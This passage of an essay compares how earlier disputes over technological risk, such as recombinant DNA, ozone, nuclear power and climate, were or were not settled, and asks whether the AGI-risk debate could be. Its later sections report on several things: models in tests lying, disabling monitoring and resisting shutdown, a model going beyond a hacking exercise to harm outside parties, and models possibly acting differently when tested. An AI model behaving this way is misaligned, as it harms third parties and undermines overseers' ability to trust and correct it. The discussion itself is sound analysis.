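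Sarewitz's argument is strongest where the parties want different things, but many people in this dispute want similar things. Most of the concerned and most sceptics want humanity to survive and would like better medicine. If they differ mainly about whether a machine would resist its makers, research on that question could change what they support. To find out, one could ask each person what they would do if the risk were ten times higher or lower than they think. Evidence could help resolve the disagreement among people whose answer changes. The rest would have to settle it by a vote or a bargain, or lose interest.

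## How disputes over earlier technologies ended, or did not

People have argued before about whether a new technology would cause a disaster. Some of those arguments ended within a few years, and others have lasted half a century. Comparing them gives some idea of when evidence leads people to agree in practice.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop on Long Island, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. The laboratory bacterium *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so a strain that carried the virus's genes might spread cancer if it escaped. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson,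 1991) traces the controversy to that call. Fredrickson wrote as an insider, having become director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975.

By 1974 biologists could copy DNA from almost any organism. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until a conference had weighed the risks. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that people feared microbes that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or caused cancer. Some scientists were sure the work risked disaster and others that it was harmless, but neither group had much data. Everyone observed the pause, although many disliked it.

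About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. On the last evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that an accident could bring, which made the scientists more determined to agree on rules themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight. It let experiments resume, with stricter safeguards for those judged more hazardous, and ruled out some for the time being. When Berg called for a show of hands the next morning, only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The day after the vote, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and full guidelines followed in June 1976.

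The loudest public argument over recombinant DNA came after most of the experts had agreed. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute around Boston, finds that biologists' own concern peaked in 1974. Two years later Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of it. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that the city council voted 5–4 to halt those experiments for three months. The halt eventually lasted six months. Meanwhile seven residents met twice a week to hear both sides, as a jury would. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, according to Cambridge Day (2026). None had done biological research. They agreed unanimously that the work should go ahead under rules adapted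 from the federal ones, and in 1977 the council unanimously made those rules law. Even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. Eight other cities and two states also passed laws, while bills in Congress failed.

The NIH loosened the federal rules as experience accumulated. It first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978, when it also added six non-biologists to its advisory committee. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In a direct test of the feared harm, published in 1979, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had done hundreds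 of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. So a procedure settled what laboratories could do, and evidence later persuaded nearly everyone that the work was safe.

Berg thinks the scientists won trust because they raised the alarm themselves, even though this hindered their own research, and let reporters watch. He also says they resolved the issue before a permanent opposition could form. That oversimplifies the history, since Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, remembers that the pause itself frightened people. They took it as an admission of guilt, reasoning that nobody would accept limits on harmless work. Berg and Neer could both be right if the pause alarmed people at first and made the scientists more credible later.

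### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they don't burn and aren't poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that the stability of these gases was also a danger. Nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, passes it on, and is free to attack again:

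Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so Molina and Rowland's theory implied more skin cancer and crop damage.

Manufacturers answered that the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was unproven. Americans still bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. The dispute then went quiet as the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, and producers stopped most of their research on substitutes. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third, which no model had predicted.

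The ozone hole gave new urgency to talks that were already under way. In September 1987 twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They acted before the science was complete, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would tie the hole to chlorine. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over northern countries too, and within days DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs. Two years later governments agreed on a full phase-out and a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

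The treaty helped to produce the substitutes that later made it easy to keep, and that people often credit for its success. Other propellants and simple pumps could already replace CFCs cheaply in spray cans, but few replacements for refrigeration were on sale in 1987. DuPont had said the year before that it could develop some in about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue, and it could expect to sell whatever replaced them. Some of the replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

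### Nuclear power

People fear that an accident at a nuclear power plant will spread radiation over a large area, or that nuclear waste will leak long after its makers are dead. Three major accidents have tested public opinion. Gallup asked Americans whether they opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, and the Pew Research Center's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Rises Amid Japanese Crisis* covers a national question about promoting nuclear power.

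| Accident | Question | Opposed before | Opposed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, March 1979 | A plant in one's own area (Gallup) | 45% (1976) | 60% (April 1979) |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine, April 1986 | A plant in one's own area (Gallup) | 60% (April 1979) | 73% (June 1986) |
| Fukushima, Japan, March 2011 | Promoting more use of nuclear power (Pew) | 47% (October 2010) | 52% (March 2011) |

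These comparisons may overstate the effect of the accidents. A Harris poll found 56% against a local plant in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, and people answered the same question in almost the same way just afterwards. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the months after the accident. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants had led opponents by 26 percentage points. The lead shrank to 1 point, recovered to 19 by August, vanished for a time when an official commission reported in the autumn, and stood at 12 the following January. The reviewer suggests that people interpreted the accident in line with what they already believed. Some were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Plous later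 found the same split in his study of nuclear breakdowns.

Even specialists have trouble saying how an accident affected public opinion. The sociologist Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Americans became ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. Yet IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Rosa's analysis showed opposition growing in the early 1980s, along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Poll results also depended on wording. After Three Mile Island, pollsters could shift measured opposition by 40 percentage points by changing the safety assurances in a question.

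American support for nuclear energy later recovered. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) puts the share in favour at 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. The low point came five years after Fukushima, when gas was cheap. The Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that the share who wanted more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with gains in both parties. Opponents still mention safety most often, while supporters most often say that nuclear power is clean. The argument about accidents didn't end, but many people began to compare reactors with carbon emissions and high energy bills. In Gallup (2026), 53% still opposed a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001.

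The same nuclear accidents affected public opinion differently from country to country. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that after Three Mile Island, opposition rose sharply in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. After Fukushima, GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) found much more opposition to new reactors in most of the countries tracked since 2005, but little change in Britain and the United States. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

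Japan's dispute over nuclear power might have looked closed for a decade after the country shut down all 54 of its reactors following the 2011 Fukushima accident. In polls from 2013 onwards, about 30% of Japanese people supported restarting them. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* puts support at 38% in 2022 and 51% in February 2023, when most people felt the burden of higher energy prices. In a different survey, Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025), 45% were in favour, 26% were against, and the rest had no opinion. Operators had restarted 14 of the 33 usable reactors by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the company that had run Fukushima began to restart one of its own reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026).

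A few years after Three Mile Island, Cohen and Lichter observed in *Nuclear Power* that public opposition to nuclear energy was growing even though most scientific experts still strongly supported it.

### Climate change

The claim that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would dangerously warm the planet became a political issue in the late 1980s. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and stronger agreements in Kyoto in 1997 and Paris in 2015. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

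Scientists moved towards agreement that humans are warming the climate. In 1991, 41% of a sample of American climate scientists said the evidence substantiated human-caused warming. When Lichter repeated the question in 2007, 74% said so (*Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers*, 2008). A separate pair of surveys found that 80% of Earth scientists accepted human-caused warming in 2009 and 91% in 2021. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found 98.7% agreement among climate specialists. Agreement among economic geologists, many of whom work for fossil-fuel companies, rose from 47% to 84%, according to a Monash Lens article (2021) by one of the researchers. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000 from the peer-reviewed literature.

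The American public responded differently. The figures below come from Gallup (2008) and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

| Belief | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of warming have begun | 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| | 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| | 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
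| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

National averages show little of this. The share of all Americans who attribute global warming to human activity has hardly changed in a decade, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Pew's figure is 48%, lower than Gallup's 64% partly because Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure. The National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports a 54-point gap between the parties in Pew's results.

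McCright and Dunlap (2011) describe a long campaign with conservative think tanks, industry associations and Republican politicians on one side, and environmental groups and Democratic politicians on the other. If voters take their view of the climate from leaders they trust, more evidence will not unite them while the leaders disagree. Some of the gap between the parties' voters may instead come from people who left the Republican Party over other issues and took their belief in climate change with them. That would widen the gap without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

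In Lichter's 2007 survey of climate scientists, 69% saw at least an even chance that the debate over humanity's role in global warming would be settled within 10 to 20 years. Scientists did come to agree in that time, but the American public was still divided 19 years after the survey.

### Three shorter cases

Farmers began to grow genetically modified crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s. Opponents feared toxins, allergies and the spread of altered genes to wild plants, and from 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved almost no new modified crops. In Pew surveys published in 2015, 88% of American scientists but only 37% of the public said genetically modified food was safe to eat. A year later the US National Academies found no good evidence that it was riskier than other food. Berg points out that countries that keep out modified food accept medicines made with the same techniques.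 This may be because a diabetic has an obvious use for insulin from altered bacteria, while a shopper gains little from maize that resists insects.

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in Hawaii to stop it, and a judge dismissed the case. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, producing as many collisions as about a million runs of the collider's programme. Critics objected that a black hole from a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, but one from the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars still exist. High-energy collisions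 began in 2010, no black holes appeared, and most people forgot the matter.

The year-2000 bug arose because many programs stored the year as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics said that countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent much less and also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Some systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. But nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs, so people still disagree about whether they were needed. If advanced AI arrives safely after years of safety research, people could disagree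 in the same way about whether the research was needed.

| Dispute | Feared harm | What people did | Expert opinion | Public opinion | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to about 1980 | New microbes escape and cause disease | Pause, conference, federal guidelines, local laws | Split, then mostly reassured | Alarm in some cities, then calm | Procedure, then sound argument |
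| Ozone layer, 1974 to about 1990 | CFCs destroy ozone and cancers increase | Spray-can bans, then a treaty | Unsure of the scale, then agreed | Many Americans gave up spray cans early | Sound argument and negotiation |
| Nuclear power, 1970s to now | Major accidents, leaking waste | Shutdowns in some countries, restarts in others | Mostly in favour | Fell after accidents, later recovered | None that lasted everywhere |
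| Climate change, late 1980s to now | Dangerous warming | Treaties, with US withdrawals | Near-unanimous on the cause | US parties moved apart | Consensus among scientists only |
| Modified food, 1990s to now | Toxins, allergies, spread of genes | Sale in some countries, bans in others | Mostly say it is safe to eat | Mostly doubtful | None |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 to 2010 | A black hole destroys the Earth | Safety review, then operation | Reassured almost from the start | Brief alarm | Sound argument, then loss of interest |
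| Year-2000 bug, 1990s to 2000 | Computers fail everywhere at once | Repairs on a huge scale | Agreed on the fault, not its scale | Worry, then mockery | The date passed, but its meaning is disputed |

### What went with closure

In the disputes that ended, people could usually test the feared harm without causing it. They gave bacteria to mice, flew aircraft through the ozone hole and looked at old stars. But a testable harm isn't enough to end a dispute. Scientists have also tested the causes of warming thoroughly, and the American public remains divided.

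The disputes over gene splicing and ozone also got feedback quickly. If gene splicing had easily produced epidemics, thousands of laboratories would have found out within a few years, and the ozone hole was reported eleven years after Molina and Rowland published their theory. Warming builds up over generations and major reactor accidents are decades apart, so each side has time to explain away the latest news. Fast feedback isn't always enough, however. Everyone learned the outcome of the year-2000 bug in one night, but it was consistent both with the repairs having worked and with the danger having been exaggerated.

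Agreement was easier when it required little disruption. Biologists could continue most of their research under the guidelines, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Moving away from fossil fuels changes almost every industry, so people who dislike that change have a strong motive to doubt the evidence for climate change.

People on both sides also trusted the citizens' board in Cambridge, or at least enough for the mayor to accept defeat. American nuclear power had no similarly trusted body in 1979. After Three Mile Island, 44% of the public rated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's performance positively and 41% negatively, and majorities accused the plant's owner of concealing the danger.

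Few people had money at stake in gene splicing when the dispute began, because the industry barely existed. That made the dispute easier to settle, but the ozone case shows that an established industry can also drop its opposition, especially if it expects to profit from the alternative. The change among economic geologists suggests that a financial interest may delay agreement without preventing it.

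### How AGI risk compares

By these standards, the AGI debate has poor prospects of being settled. Researchers can test present systems for some dangers, such as deception or resistance to shutdown, but they can't test a superintelligence before someone builds one. They also have no natural evidence equivalent to the cosmic rays that reassured physicists about the collider. People discover ordinary failures quickly because companies release new models every few months and millions of people use them, but evidence about loss of control may come too late to be useful.

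The alternatives are weak as well. Systems that do one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could deliver some of the benefits with less risk, but they can't replace a general assistant for most customers. A closer equivalent of the CFC substitutes would be a way to make general systems reliably controllable at little extra cost, which nobody has yet. It could improve the prospects of a settlement more than any other single development, because it would make agreement easier and give researchers something definite to test. Governments are setting up regulators and testing institutes, but none has the standing with both camps that the citizens' board had in Cambridge.

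Entrenched interests are the biggest obstacle to settling the dispute over AGI. Berg and his colleagues stopped work when gene splicing was still an academic subject. But AI companies already have investors, customers and military clients, and their governments fear falling behind other countries.

It helps the AGI debate that some of the people building the technology raised the alarm, as happened with recombinant DNA. But while the biologists who signed the 1974 letter stopped the experiments they had warned about, the heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement in 2023 went on building more capable systems. They may have good reasons, for instance that a less careful rival would take their place, but they have given up less than the biologists did, so their warning is easier to dismiss as marketing.

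AGI risk is closer to nuclear power and climate change than to recombinant DNA in the interests and costs involved. If the first two are any guide, countries will decide separately, and some will reverse their decisions after an accident or a change in prices.

### How far to trust the comparison

Seven cases are too few to work out which condition matters most, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. Recombinant DNA had nearly all of them, so that case can't be used to tell which one closed the dispute. There is also a risk of calling a procedure trusted just because people ended up accepting it. Fredrickson similarly argues that the absence of any disaster since Asilomar should not count as evidence of whether the conference acted wisely, because nobody there could have known that none would follow.

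Famous disputes are the ones that lasted or frightened many people. Historians rarely write about a scare that ended in three weeks, when a laboratory sent back a reassuring result. A list of well-known cases therefore makes technological controversies look harder to settle than they usually are.

Sceptics of AGI risk can cite recombinant DNA and the collider, where the feared disaster never came, while those who are concerned can cite ozone and climate change, where the scientists who gave the warning were right. We can't tell from these cases which group AGI belongs to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked and left people time to adapt. That comparison is useful only if AI spreads slowly and remains a tool, and much of the dispute is about whether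 it will.

Asilomar is an especially popular model, and people have called for new Asilomars on other technologies for decades. Cambridge Day lists AI among the modern parallels to Cambridge's gene-splicing debate. *Trust in Science*, which examines the proposed ban on editing human embryos, asks whether elements of Asilomar would have the same power in a new setting. Berg himself doubted it, writing in 2004 that disputes over stem cells and modified crops involved economic self-interest and nearly irreconcilable values, and that a conference on them would end in acrimony. He was not writing about AI, but the AGI debate has both features.

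AGI also differs from all seven earlier cases because an AI system may be able to detect a test and behave differently during it. CFCs, for example, destroyed ozone by the same reactions whether or not anyone was measuring them.

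## Questions about AI that were once disputed and how they were settled

In February 2009 a group of leading AI researchers met at Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of their field. They chose the site partly because Berg's conference on recombinant DNA had made it a symbol of scientists taking responsibility. The biologists had paused their experiments because their science was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

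The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had set up the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell among the panel's members. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It also supported more research on checking what complex systems will do, and warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns.

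AI researchers had good reason to distrust bold forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites his prediction in a 2016 review. But in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman wrote that within five years of the panel a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

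### Whether machines could reach expert level soon

Many people still thought the danger was remote. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected about 35 objections to worrying about AI. The first, which he labelled "Too Far", is that superintelligence is hundreds or even thousands of years away, so working on its safety today is a waste of effort. He replied that making AI safe might take even longer than building it, and that superintelligence might come early. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a partisan who compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change.

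Scores on three difficult tests have since risen very quickly.

| Test | Task | Earlier score | Score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2) |
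| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many disciplines | 8% (best model, early 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, using tools) |

The earlier scores come from the papers that introduced the tests: *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues (2025), *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), and *Humanity's Last Exam* by Phan and colleagues (2025). Anthropic published the later score for Humanity's Last Exam in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The other two later scores appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

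The software around a model affects these scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. OpenAI had already raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning. But differences in settings don't explain the rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months.

The mathematical results of 2026 are stronger evidence than any exam, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

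These results, which came five years after Yampolskiy's list, make it hard to doubt that machines can do expert intellectual work. They have also changed forecasts. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited mathematics when he predicted that superintelligence would arrive earlier.

Test scores can't settle some sceptics' objections. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping protein models, chess programs and chatbots together is part of a marketing pitch. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers have a different objection. They consider language models a dead end and want new designs.

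The 2009 panel was wrong about some things, but its main judgement has not been disproved. There has been no intelligence explosion or large-scale loss of control, and the panel gave no dates. However, it reassured the public partly because AI was advancing gradually, which is no longer true.

### Whether models would deceive people and resist shutdown

Instrumental convergence implies that capable systems will resist shutdown. One objection on Yampolskiy's list is that self-preservation drives "don't just appear" and somebody would have to program them in. Another is that people can always turn the machine off.

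In tests since 2024, researchers have repeatedly seen models lie about what they had done, try to disable monitoring, and interfere with programs that were about to shut them down. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI and found behaviour consistent with scheming in models from several companies. Nobody had programmed these systems to deceive their testers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is concerned about AGI risk, told the New York Times, in an interview that Prospect quotes, "We're catching our AIs lying".

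Few informed people now deny that such behaviour occurs, but they disagree about what it means. Researchers often design a test so that a model can reach its goal only by breaking a rule. A sceptic can say that the model is completing a familiar kind of story, or giving one instruction too much weight over another. A concerned person can answer that a machine can do damage without a deep wish to survive, and that people will give real systems conflicting instructions too.

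The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models realised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

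To find out which explanation is right, researchers could observe the models in ordinary use, or suppress their ability to recognise tests and then test them. If bad behaviour returned in that test, the training would look less effective.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were better understood as the result of a misconfiguration than as evidence of misaligned goals, and that it later retreated from this claim. A misconfiguration can explain why a model was able to reach outside systems, but not why it attacked them.

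METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, grades incidents on separate scales for deceptiveness and for how far an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) knowingly went beyond what the user intended. People who disagree about whether a model has goals could still agree on many of the grades, though part of their disagreement would return when they judged whether an agent acted "knowingly".

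### Whether AI would speed up AI research

One objection on Yampolskiy's list is that self-improvement is impossible, which would rule out Good's intelligence explosion. For decades neither side had anything to measure, but companies now publish figures.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that in October agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The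 median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day.

A 46% success rate doesn't mean that research goes 46% faster. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks, which would otherwise take 30 hours. The agents complete 4.6 of them on average, saving 13.8 hours. If the researcher spends half an hour checking each attempt, or five hours in total, the net saving is 8.8 hours. The work then takes 21.2 hours, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast.

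Even perfect agents would help only with the work people give them. In a LessWrong discussion of an estimate by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter illustrated this with a simple model. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and everything else has to keep pace with it, making coding instant can at most double total output. The limit would rise if AI also chose experiments and interpreted results.

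OpenAI's own account supports some of this caution. In its September report, the company wrote that people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning was a tiny part of agents' work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers ran more experiments in 2026, but they also had more computing power. OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures.

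Outsiders have even less evidence about Anthropic. METR got unusual access to the company's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

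AI speeds up AI research, but the company that has published the most detailed figures also gives good reasons not to read too much into them. Nobody has settled whether the gains will compound, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next by more than the previous generation did. Whether they do matters far more to AGI risk than the present speed-up.

### Predictions that failed

People worried about AI risk have also made mistakes. According to Open Philanthropy, I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That meant between about 1972 and 1989, but nobody built one in that period. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence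 of misuse.

Other predictions were early rather than wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By that September it wasn't doing so across the industry, although AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. Missing a deadline by a year matters if somebody used the prediction to argue for an emergency law, but it is weak evidence of where the technology is heading.

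The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. That date is still a year away, but critics say progress is already behind the scenario's schedule. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the scenario implied agents would by now succeed 80% of the time on tasks more than 110 times as long as those they manage at that rate inside OpenAI and Google. A projection from METR's benchmark put the task length for the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026, while the figure from OpenAI's own work was about 12 minutes.

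Naam compares clean test problems with messy jobs, so part of the gap comes from the difference between the tasks. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the jobs may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which publishes less, may be well ahead. The test is also strict, because an agent that completes 79% of some kind of task is useful but falls short of the 80% threshold.

Better AI can make a factual dispute harder to settle, because the people who write the tests run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged from other evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*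 (2026) that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

### What people argue about instead

Many sceptics have moved from disputing what AI can do to disputing how fast it can change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity. They separate inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, and argue that each step has its own limits on speed. They expected the economic and social effects to take decades. They also wrote that people could stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and called the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

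OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes how odd it was that daily life carried on after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) updated the position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by AI agents. The three authors still think organisations will set the pace. AI might find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials take years, so they want to ask how to speed up trials safely.

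The argument is more convincing for the economy than for existential risk. A hospital's caution slows the adoption of a new drug, but a terrorist with a pathogen doesn't need a hospital's approval, and neither would an AI system that had escaped its owners' control. Kapoor and colleagues answer that alignment is only one of many defences, and that society should become more resilient to attacks and accidents. The main question left is whether resilience can improve as fast as AI systems do.

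People also argue about why present systems are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". The previous report rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

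METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), found the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. The reviewers also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

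Two engineers might similarly agree that a bridge is safe, one because it is well built and the other because only bicycles use it, but they will disagree once someone wants to drive a lorry across. METR's reason for calm weakens as models become more capable, so the two organisations' agreement about the models of July 2026 is weak evidence that they will agree about the next ones.

### Progress or moving goalposts

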